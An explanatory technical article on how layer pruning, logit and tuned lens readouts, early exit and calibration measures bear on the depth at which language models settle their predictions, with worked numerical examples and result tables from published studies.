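# Layer pruning as evidence on where language models finalize their predictions

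## Layers, predictions and confidence in a language model

Layer pruning means deleting whole layers from a trained neural network. Engineers use it to make large language models smaller and faster. Researchers also use it as an experiment, because if a model gives the same answers without some of its layers, those layers were unnecessary for those answers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted up to roughly half the layers of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, before its scores on common question-answering benchmarks collapsed.

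The layers that matter least to such scores are mostly near the output. This may mean that the answer is already fixed partway through the network and that later layers change little except the confidence attached to it. Finding out at what depth the answer is fixed, and what the layers after that point do, requires some background on how a layer contributes to a prediction and how researchers measure answers and confidence. The choice of measurement matters because deleting a layer can leave one measurement unchanged and make another much worse.

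### From token to prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. The models in these experiments are decoder-only transformers, the design used in the GPT and Llama families. Each has a fixed vocabulary, with 32,000 tokens in Llama-2 and about 152,000 in Alibaba's Qwen models.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation step by step. The model first looks up each token in a learned table, the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The token's row, a list of a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model, becomes its starting vector. Each position in the text then has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it.

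A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from elsewhere in the text: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds that result to the stream as well. Modern models rescale the vector before it enters each sublayer, a step known as normalization, but the stream itself passes by unscaled. If $f$ stands for everything one layer computes and $\theta^{(\ell)}$ for the weights of layer $\ell$, the whole layer comes down to one line:

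$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and Llama-2-70B has 80, each with its own weights. "Late layers" means roughly the second half of a model's layers. The final layer often behaves differently from the layers just before it, so it needs separate mention.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by another learned matrix, the unembedding matrix. This produces one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

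$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The token with the highest logit always has the highest probability and is the model's top answer. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities. Doubling all three, to 6, 4 and 0, keeps the same order but raises the top probability to 0.88. A network can therefore make a prediction look more or less confident without changing the top answer.

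### What a deletion does to the sum

Because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, the recursion unrolls into a sum over all $L$ layers:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

The unembedding step is linear, so the logits split up the same way. As Ferrando and colleagues show, each attention head and each MLP makes its own additive contribution to the score of each token. (In models that also normalize the stream just before unembedding, the split holds only if one treats the normalizing scale as a constant.)

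A layer can be deleted because every layer takes in and puts out a vector of the same length and adds to the same running sum. An engineer can remove a layer and connect its old input directly to the next one, and the remaining terms still add up to a vector the unembedding matrix can process. If there were many terms and each depended only on the original input $x^{(0)}$, losing one would hardly matter.

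But the terms do depend on each other. Gromov and colleagues write out what happens on deleting layer $\ell-1$. The next layer now receives the vector from before the deletion point:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + f(x^{(\ell-1)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

Layer $\ell$ received no such inputs in training. Its output changes, which changes the input to layer $\ell+1$, and so on up to the model's output.

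A toy network shows the two kinds of damage. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1, and each of three layers adds half of its input. The stream goes 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375, and the layers contribute 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125. Without the first layer, the stream ends at 2.25, a drop of 1.125. The deleted term accounts for only 0.5 of that drop, and the other 0.625 is lost because the two remaining layers receive smaller inputs and add less. Deleting the third layer also lowers the output by 1.125, but all of that is the layer's own term, since no layers come after it.

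Ferrando and colleagues describe another way to see this, from earlier work on residual networks. In this view, a residual network acts like an ensemble of many shallower networks, one for each path through it, where a path can pass through or skip any given layer. The toy network has eight paths, and their contributions (1, three times 0.5, three times 0.25, and 0.125) add up to 3.375. Deleting any one layer breaks the four paths that run through it and leaves the other four unchanged. Real layers are nonlinear and do not separate into paths this neatly, but the picture explains why deleting a layer does some damage without always making the network fail.

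The damage from deleting a layer depends largely on how much that layer was changing the residual stream. If its output was nearly the same as its input, the next layer receives almost what it would have received anyway. Gromov and colleagues reasoned that depth matters too, because a mismatch introduced early can spread through more layers. Before running their experiments, they therefore expected deep layers to be easier to remove.

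### Two ways of testing a model

Most pruning studies report accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. The best known is MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects with four options per question. In the standard procedure the model does not write an answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain the evaluation software that many of these studies use, spell out the steps. The software appends one option to the question, runs the model over the joined text, and looks up the log-probability of each token in the option given everything before it. The option's score is the total:

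$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

It does this for every option and counts the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. Long options are at a disadvantage, since each extra token adds another negative number, so evaluators often divide the score by the option's length in tokens or bytes.

What counts as an "option" also varies. In the cloze format, the software scores the text of each answer. In the MMLU format, the prompt lists the options and the software scores only the letters A to D. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured Mistral-7B at 50.1% in the cloze format and 72.4% with letters. The older GPT-NeoX-20B did better in the cloze format, with 38.0% compared with 26.6%, close to guessing, with letters. A claim that a pruned model "keeps its accuracy" therefore applies only to the format used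 in the test.

Multiple-choice scoring demands little of the output distribution, because the correct option only has to be more probable than a few specific alternatives. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) breaks the calculation into three stages. The first takes the probability of the correct option over the whole vocabulary. The second discards every token outside the listed options and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The third records only whether the correct option came first.

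Suppose an intact model gives the four answer letters probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, with the correct one first. After pruning, it gives them 0.020, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005, and the other 96% of the probability goes to tokens that aren't answers. Multiple-choice scoring marks both models correct. The chosen answer can also change while the probability of the correct option stays the same. If that option has probability 0.4, it wins when its rivals have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but loses when one of them has 0.5.

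Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how much information is lost between these scoring steps by calculating, for each question, how closely each score correlated with training compute in five model families. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions showed a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the raw log-probability of the correct option. Only about 40% did when the score was restricted to the listed options, and converting it to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The study examined scaling rather than pruning, but the scores are calculated the same way in both cases, so accuracy can stay flat while the underlying probabilities change considerably.

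In open generation, which is a harder test than multiple choice, the model receives the question without options and produces its answer token by token, with each new token becoming part of the input for the next. At every step, the model has to pick the right token from its entire vocabulary. With software that always picks the most likely token, the pruned model in the example above would make an error at the first step if any incorrect token had a probability above 0.020. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes this as the difference between discrimination and generation, and argues that the options allow shortcuts that a model could not use if it had to produce the answer.

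In open generation, a program has to find the answer in free text, usually by pattern matching, and it may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Biderman and colleagues point out that likelihood scoring can still rank weak models that cannot write a usable answer, which is an advantage with damaged networks. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) tested models on advanced mathematics questions with three options each. It ranked the options by likelihood for open-weight models but had to use generated text for closed ones.

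Random guessing scores 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions and 50% on yes/no questions, but almost zero in open generation, so equal drops in percentage points may not mean equal damage.

### Loss, confidence and calibration

Cross-entropy loss, which training minimizes, is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing uniformly among ten tokens. Guessing uniformly over Llama-2's vocabulary gives a perplexity of 32,000 and a loss of $\log 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$. Gromov and colleagues divide each model's loss by this uniform-guessing value so that they can compare models with different vocabularies. Comparing a pruned model with its original needs no such correction,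 because both split text into the same tokens.

Loss reflects changes in a model's probabilities that don't affect accuracy. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.7 to 0.4 but that token is still the most likely one, accuracy is unchanged, while the loss on that token rises from 0.36 to 0.92.

Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its top answer. For multiple-choice questions, its value depends on whether it is computed over the whole vocabulary or only among the answer letters. In the leaked-probability example, the top option has a confidence of 0.02 over the vocabulary and 0.5 among the four letters.

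A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) writes it as:

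$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take 100 questions and two bins, split at a confidence of 0.5:

| Bin | Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 18 (45%) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 (75%) | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.11. The model is slightly underconfident on the hard questions and clearly overconfident on the easy ones. With a single bin, these errors would partly cancel, and the same predictions would give an ECE of 0.07 (average confidence 0.70, accuracy 63%). ECE therefore depends on the number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 in their main results. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026), a study of calibration after removing attention sublayers, used 10.

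A low ECE also does not mean that a model predicts well. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that, for every input, outputs the overall frequency of the event it predicts. This classifier is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one input from another. Similarly, a model so badly damaged by pruning that it guesses among four options with a confidence of 0.25 each time would be right about a quarter of the time and have an ECE near zero.

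A model's confidence can also change while its answers stay the same. Guo and colleagues showed this with temperature scaling, which corrects confidence by dividing all the logits by a single positive number $T$ before applying softmax. This doesn't reorder the logits, so accuracy stays exactly the same. On a 110-layer image classifier, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. If late layers only rescaled the logits in this way, removing them would not change any answers. But the architecture doesn't limit them to rescaling. Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, and depending on its direction, that vector may widen the gaps between logits or give a different token the highest logit.

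## What it means for a prediction to be finalized at a layer

A claim that a model finalizes its prediction by layer 20 can mean three different things. It can mean that the top answer decoded from the residual stream at layer 20 is already the one the model will output (answer agreement). It can mean that the whole probability distribution decoded there already equals the final one, so the confidence is settled as well (distribution agreement). Or it can mean that the model would give the same answer with the layers after 20 removed (removability).

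Answer agreement at a single layer is weak evidence that a prediction is final, because the top token can change in later layers and then change back. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) therefore defines a saturation layer, after which the top token stays the same through to the output. The definition also applies to lower-ranked tokens. In one example, the top token, "toy", stops changing at layer 44, the second, "ball", at layer 45, and the third, "ribbon", at layer 46. At layer 44, that prediction has answer agreement, but its distribution is still changing.

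A multiple-choice question shows how much can change after the top answer has settled. Suppose the final logits for four options are 2, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and decoding an earlier layer gives exactly half of each:

| Option | Earlier logit | Earlier probability | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.09 |
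| D | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.5 | 0.06 |

A ranks first at both layers, so accuracy is the same at both, but cross-entropy differs. If A is correct, the loss falls from 0.75 at the earlier layer to 0.37 at the output. If B is correct, the loss rises from 1.50 to 1.87 because the later layers put more probability on A.

The halved logits also make the answer easier to overturn. If a disturbance adds 1 to B's logit, A's logit is still higher at the output (2 against 1.5), but B's is now higher at the earlier layer (1.25 against 1). Confidence therefore affects accuracy when the logits are disturbed, as they are by pruning.

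### How the three meanings come apart

Two identical distributions have the same top answer. But measured agreement is always approximate, and two very close distributions can have different top answers if the leading answers are nearly tied. For example, one distribution might give answers A and B probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, while the other gives them 0.40 and 0.41.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, found gaps of this kind in real models. They compared each layer's output with the final layer's by the cosine similarity of the logits and by the overlap between the ten highest-ranked tokens. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the logits stayed similar to the final ones across the layers while the top ten kept changing, because small differences reordered tokens with close logits. In Qwen2-7B, by contrast, the top-ten overlap rose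 in the later layers, but the cosine similarity of the logits was low or negative in most layers.

Cosine similarity between logits is an imperfect measure of how closely two distributions agree. It ignores scale, so the halved logits in the table would get a perfect score of 1 despite the difference in confidence. Adding a constant to every logit also changes the similarity, even though the probabilities stay the same.

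Removing layers can change a model's answer even when the distribution before those layers exactly matches the final one. Suppose a 32-layer model is choosing between A and B, and after layer 20 A's logit is 1 higher than B's. Layers 21 to 31 add 2 to this lead and the final layer subtracts 2, so A ends with a lead of 1. The distribution at layer 20 equals the final one, and A leads throughout. But if layers 21 to 31 are deleted and the final layer still subtracts 2, the lead becomes −1 and the model answers B.

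The reverse can happen with just two layers that do the same job. Suppose B leads A by 0.5 after layer 20, and two later layers each add 1 to A's logit. The intact model answers A. Deleting either later layer still leaves A ahead by 0.5, so each is removable alone, even though the top answer at layer 20 was B. Deleting both gives B. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports deleting the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time and finding that only deleting the first did serious damage. This result is compatible with early finalization, but also with many late layers that can compensate for one another's removal.

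### Reading a prediction out of a layer

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream at an earlier layer $\ell$, after the usual final normalization:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{(\ell)}) = \text{Norm}(x^{(\ell)})\,W_U$$

The formula sets the contributions of all layers after $\ell$ to zero. For a single next-token prediction, the result is therefore exactly what the model would output with those layers deleted, including the final one.

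When the logit lens gives nonsense at a layer, the layer may already hold the answer in another encoding. Suppose the residual stream is a pair of numbers, and the unembedding matrix takes token A's logit from the first number and token B's from the second. Layer 20 stores the evidence for A in the second position, as (0.5, 2), so the logit lens gives B there. Layer 25 then swaps the two numbers, and the model answers A. The choice was already made at layer 20, but it was not yet in the form the unembedding matrix uses. Layer 25 is still necessary because without the swap the model would answer B.

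Belrose and colleagues found many such failures. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their example text. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token, which is seldom a plausible continuation. The logit lens also systematically gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, even though the models are very different in size.

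Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer, which they call a translator:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x^{(\ell)}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell\, x^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens wrongly treats as zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's encoding into the one the unembedding matrix decodes. In the two-number example, it would learn to swap the numbers back. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, not the model's weights, to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Training doesn't use the correct next token, so it doesn't reward the translator for learning facts that the model lacks.

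A trained translator could still rely on a pattern that merely accompanies the answer. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream whose erasure changed the lens's output most, then erased the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction whose erasure had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. Erasing directions that the lens hardly used still changed the model's output somewhat, so the lens may miss some of the information that the later layers use.

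The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. Belrose and colleagues compared the depth at which Pythia-12B's top answer for each example stopped changing with how late in training the model settled on that answer. On QQP, a set of question pairs, some of them duplicates, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

Even the layer just before the last can be hard to interpret. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, applied the logit lens to Llama3-8B-Instruct as it wrote calls to external tools. Layers 5 and 15 gave random-looking fragments, and layer 25 gave words on the right topic. For a question about rain in Sydney, layer 31 of 32 still gave a jumble of "weather", pieces of the city's name and stray text about the chance of rain, while the final output was a clean call to a forecasting tool. The logit lens alone cannot show whether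 layer 32 made a choice or only converted an earlier one into the output encoding.

### Early guesses and late choices

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave each model Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with about a third at the output. Roughly 80% of these first-layer predictions changed before the output, as did nearly all first-layer predictions of rarer tokens.

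Gupta and colleagues interpret the early predictions as statistical guesses, made before the model has gathered much context. The lens itself might also produce this pattern, because when a vector contains nothing the translator can use, the translator's best output gives common tokens their average probability. To test this, they trained a new lens in which the token "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight. It was still the second most frequent early prediction, which suggests that the pattern isn't purely a training artifact, though they changed the weight of only one token. Either way, the top token at the first layer is rarely the final one.

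Their multiple-choice results are more direct evidence about finalization. On MMLU and three other tasks with fixed answers, they gave the models four worked examples and tracked the average rank of each allowed answer through the layers. The allowed answers usually rose to the top of the vocabulary within the first half of the model, but the choice between them came later. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B kept switching its top letter, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer.

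An intervention supports part of this account. Gupta and colleagues took the vector at the answer position while a model processed a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D after an insertion in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after an insertion in the later layers. In three of the models, this switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed the valid options filling the top ranks. The exception was Llama3-8B, where the lens showed the transition too late because invalid answers such as "neutral" stayed among the top tokens.

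The experiment shows where the model settles on the set of options, but it does not test where the model chooses among them. Testing the choice would require inserting a vector from another MMLU question with a different answer.

The depth also depends on the token, so no single layer marks the point of finalization for a whole model, or even for a whole answer. When the models recalled facts correctly, single-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. The first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both, but later tokens needed fewer layers. In Pythia-6.9B's three-token answers, the tokens first reached the top rank at about layers 27, 20 and 12, in that order. In ordinary text, determiners such as "the" first reached it around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. A token can lose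 the top rank after first reaching it, but Gupta and colleagues found the same ordering for parts of speech when they counted only the last time a token took the top rank.

Late layers can also replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing incorrectly labeled examples. The accuracy of predictions decoded with the tuned lens peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 at an early layer and fell to chance by the output.

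### Stopping at an intermediate layer

If answers settle early, a program could decode a prediction after each layer and stop once it looks final. This method, called early exit, can use a different number of layers for each input, unlike pruning.

*Not All Layers of LLMs Are Necessary During Inference* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdaInfer, an early-exit system for Llama 2 and OPT models. After each layer, AdaInfer decodes a token distribution, and a small classifier decides whether to stop based on the top token's probability and its gap to the runner-up. The classifier is trained to predict whether a layer's top token matches the final layer's, but its inputs measure confidence. In the four-option example, the gap is 0.25 at the earlier layer and 0.54 at the output, so a cautious stopping rule might run all the remaining layers even though the answer never changes.

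AdaInfer skipped 17.8% of the layers on average. It exited earliest on sentiment classification, where it skipped up to 43% of the layers in Llama2-13B and used about 23 of 40. On question answering it skipped 9% to 20%. The tasks also differed when Fan and colleagues stopped Llama2-7B at fixed depths. Sentiment accuracy matched the full model's by layer 24 of 32, while MMLU accuracy tended to keep rising with depth.

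Fan and colleagues say their method loses less than 1% in accuracy, but some of their results are worse. In Llama2-13B, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 92.65% on sentiment and from 52.9% to 48.35% on the reading-comprehension test SQuAD. Llama2-70B lost between 1% and 25%, depending on the task, when the prompt contained worked examples. The speedups were also modest, ranging from 1.02 to 1.05 times on MMLU and from 1.04 to 1.30 times on sentiment. They had not extended the method to answers generated over many tokens.

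Wei and colleagues later tested newer models under more generous conditions. They gave their program advance access to how similar each layer's logits were to the final ones, which no working system could have. The program stopped once the similarity passed a threshold, chosen to skip as many layers as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy to about 5%.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, all layers | MMLU layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, all layers | GSM8K layers skipped |
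|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% | 4.69% | 21% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54% | 0.18% | 37% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% | 0.32% | 85% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% | 0.00% | 53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.10% | 54% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 7.26% | 61% | 4.48% |

Four of the six models could skip almost nothing. Each benchmark score is based on only 100 questions, and Qwen2-7B's 24% on MMLU is no better than guessing, so that score provides little evidence. The figures also don't set an upper limit on answer agreement, because a layer with the right top token but dissimilar logits did not count as a place to stop. The program decoded layers without a translator, so a different encoding would also have prevented an exit. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that extra training or added prediction heads can make early exit work better.

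Training history also seems to affect where predictions are finalized. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less similar to the final layer as training went on. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B aligned with its final logits at a later layer than the base version did. Larger models generally scored higher on Wei and colleagues' measure of suitability for early exit, which combines the share of layers skipped with similarity to the final layer. Evidence of early finalization in Llama 2 may therefore not apply to newer models of the same size.

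### Deletion compared with readout

Deleting layers is an intervention, so it can show that an answer does not depend on them. But the pruned model is a different network from the original. If its answer changes, the cause may be a mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap rather than the loss of anything the deleted layers computed. Healing, a short round of training after pruning, can repair the mismatch, but a correct answer may then depend partly on what the remaining layers learned during that training. Even if the answer stays the same, the deleted layers may have contributed to it in the intact model, with other layers compensating after their removal.

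A readout does not change the network, so it describes the computation that takes place, but its evidence is only correlational. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, cautions that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses or will output. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and they may depend on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

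Inserting a vector from another input, as Gupta and colleagues did, combines some advantages of both methods because it tests cause and effect while keeping every layer in place. But the inserted vector comes from a different context, so the later layers may again receive a combination of inputs that the intact model would never produce.

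## How many layers can be removed before accuracy falls

Gromov and colleagues deleted larger and larger blocks of neighboring layers from seven open-weight models and measured accuracy and loss after each deletion. The models were three sizes of Llama-2, two sizes of Qwen, Mistral-7B, and Microsoft's Phi-2, and they ranged from 2.7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Choosing a block and healing the gap

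The method starts from a number of layers to remove, $n$. For every possible starting layer $\ell$, it compares the vector that enters layer $\ell$ with the vector that enters layer $\ell+n$. The more similar the two are, the less the $n$ layers between them change the stream. If $u$ and $v$ are the two vectors at the last token of the text, the distance is the angle $\theta$ between them, divided by $\pi$:

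$$d(x^{(\ell)}, x^{(\ell+n)}) = \frac{\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Two vectors pointing the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 0.5. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, and one of 0.99 to a distance of 0.045. The method uses the last token because its vector is the only one that depends on the whole text.

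Gromov and colleagues averaged this distance over 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text that developers often use for pretraining. They then chose the starting layer with the smallest average:

$$\ell^*(n) = \arg\min_\ell \; d(x^{(\ell)}, x^{(\ell+n)})$$

A 32-layer model with $n = 8$ has 25 candidate blocks to compare. The last step is to delete the chosen block and pass its input directly to the layer that followed it.

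Each pruned model was tested both before and after healing, a short round of training meant to repair the damage from pruning. Healing used QLoRA, a memory-efficient method that stores the model's weights at 4-bit precision and keeps them frozen. To each selected weight matrix $W$, here in the MLP sublayers, QLoRA adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and it trains only $B$ and $A$. Healing took 5,000 steps of 16 text sequences each. Sequences were 2,048 tokens long for models up to 7B and 4,096 for larger ones, so the total was 164 or 328 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the roughly 2 trillion used to train Llama-2 originally.

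Healing used text from C4, so it did not train the models on the benchmark questions. But the healed MMLU scores may be slightly inflated, because Gromov and colleagues used MMLU accuracy to choose the width of the added matrices for models that performed worse with the default width. In Mistral-7B, narrower matrices improved MMLU accuracy but worsened the loss on C4.

### Accuracy stays flat, then collapses

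On MMLU, accuracy stayed close to the original score as the deleted block grew, then dropped suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came at a different depth in each model family:

| Model | Share of layers removed when MMLU falls to chance | In layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 45–55% | about 14–18 of 32 in the 7B model, 36–44 of 80 in the 70B model |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | about 11 of 32 |
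| Phi-2 | 25% | about 8 of 32 |
| Qwen (7B, 14B) | 20% | about 6 of 32 in the 7B model, 8 of 40 in the 14B model |

The curves for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about supplied passages, had the same shape, and accuracy again dropped somewhere between 20% and 55% of layers removed. Healing had a larger effect on BoolQ than on MMLU. On MMLU, it raised scores modestly, and the drop came after slightly more layers had been removed.

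The result doesn't seem to depend on details of the experiment. In Llama-2-13B, changing the number or order of worked examples in the prompt, or the random seed for healing, had little effect on the MMLU curve. But the position of the deleted layers mattered. In Llama-2-7B, deleting early or randomly chosen layers gave worse MMLU scores than deleting the block with the smallest angular distance.

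Larger and deeper models could generally lose more layers before accuracy fell. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may have had more training relative to their size, leaving fewer spare parameters, or that depth itself lets a model lose more layers. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

Without healing, the loss on C4 jumped toward the level of uniform guessing at about the same point where benchmark accuracy fell. After healing, the loss rose slowly and roughly linearly as more layers were removed, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. In Llama-2-70B, this slow rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A healed model with 60% of its layers missing could therefore still predict web text fairly well while doing no better than chance on MMLU.

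In the flat part of the MMLU curve, loss was already rising, so the pruned model's output distribution had diverged at least slightly from the original model's while accuracy held steady. Individual answers may also have changed, since a pruned model can lose some correct answers and gain as many others. On tests of math and commonsense reasoning, scores had no flat region and fell with any amount of pruning.

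### The final layer and the layers just before it

In all seven models, the angular distance was at or near its maximum for blocks that included the final layer. The smallest distances were mostly between other late layers. Gromov and colleagues concluded that the final layer should always be kept, and they kept it in their pruned models. The Qwen models also had some unusually similar early layers, which may be why they tolerated less pruning.

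These patterns suggested a simpler rule that needs no measurement: keep the final layer and delete the $n$ layers just before it. For Llama-2-70B, removing 20 layers means deleting layers 60 to 79 and connecting layer 59 directly to layer 80. Without healing, accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ fell quickly to near chance, and C4 loss rose steeply even after small deletions. With healing, the simple rule nearly matched the angular-distance method on all three measures.

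Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch at the gap rather than teaching the model new knowledge. Healing used only a small amount of ordinary web text, which supports that interpretation. But the failure before healing counts against a simple version of early finalization, in which layer 59 already holds the answer in a form that layer 80 can use. Healing trained additions throughout the remaining MLP sublayers, so it could have changed the encoding or replaced some of the removed layers' computation.

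Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *ShortGPT* that the final layer matters mostly because of its MLP sublayer. They measured the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on 100 samples from PG19, a collection of books. Deleting the whole final layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only the layer's MLP raised it to 12.35, and deleting only its attention sublayer raised it to 7.65. They suggest that this MLP works with the unembedding matrix as part of the token classifier.

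If Men and colleagues' explanation is right, the final layer should matter less when a model doesn't have to predict tokens. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, Thennal, Fischer and Biemann (2024) tested models that produce text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages for search and comparison. They removed the final layer and those just before it from four models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models for 1,000 steps on the embedding task. They could remove up to 30% of the layers with negligible loss in performance. The result fits the explanation, though the training could also have taught earlier layers to replace the final one.

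### ShortGPT and the Block Influence score

ShortGPT, the pruning method of Men and colleagues, scores each layer separately instead of searching for one continuous block. The score, Block Influence (BI), is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output:

$$\text{BI}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \cos\theta_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\theta_t^{(\ell)}$ is the angle between the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at token $t$ and the vector that leaves it, and $N$ is the number of token positions in a set of sample texts. A low score means the layer barely changes the direction of the stream. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores, which need not be adjacent. Men and colleagues did not heal the model with further training afterward.

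They removed about a quarter of the parameters from two Llama-2 models and two models from the Chinese company Baichuan, then tested them on 13 English and Chinese benchmarks:

| Model | Parameters removed | Average score, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 47.8 → 41.2 | 45.4 → 44.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.6% | 55.1 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 54.7 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 57.7 → 49.1 | 53.9 → 45.8 |
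| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 62.3 → 54.4 | 59.5 → 52.1 |

(For the pruned Llama-2-13B, the paper's introduction gives an MMLU score of 52.2, which conflicts with the 54.7 in its results.)

The pruned models' averages are 85% to 92% of the original scores, but these percentages overstate how much ability remains because they include points a model could earn by guessing. Guessing every MMLU answer would yield 55% of Llama-2-7B's score. On two of the 13 benchmarks, the intact Llama-2-7B was already at chance, so pruning could hardly lower its scores. The averages also hide a failure on XSum, which requires the model to generate a summary. Llama-2-7B fell from 19.4 to 0.7 and Baichuan2-7B from 20.8 to almost zero, although the two 13B models declined much less.

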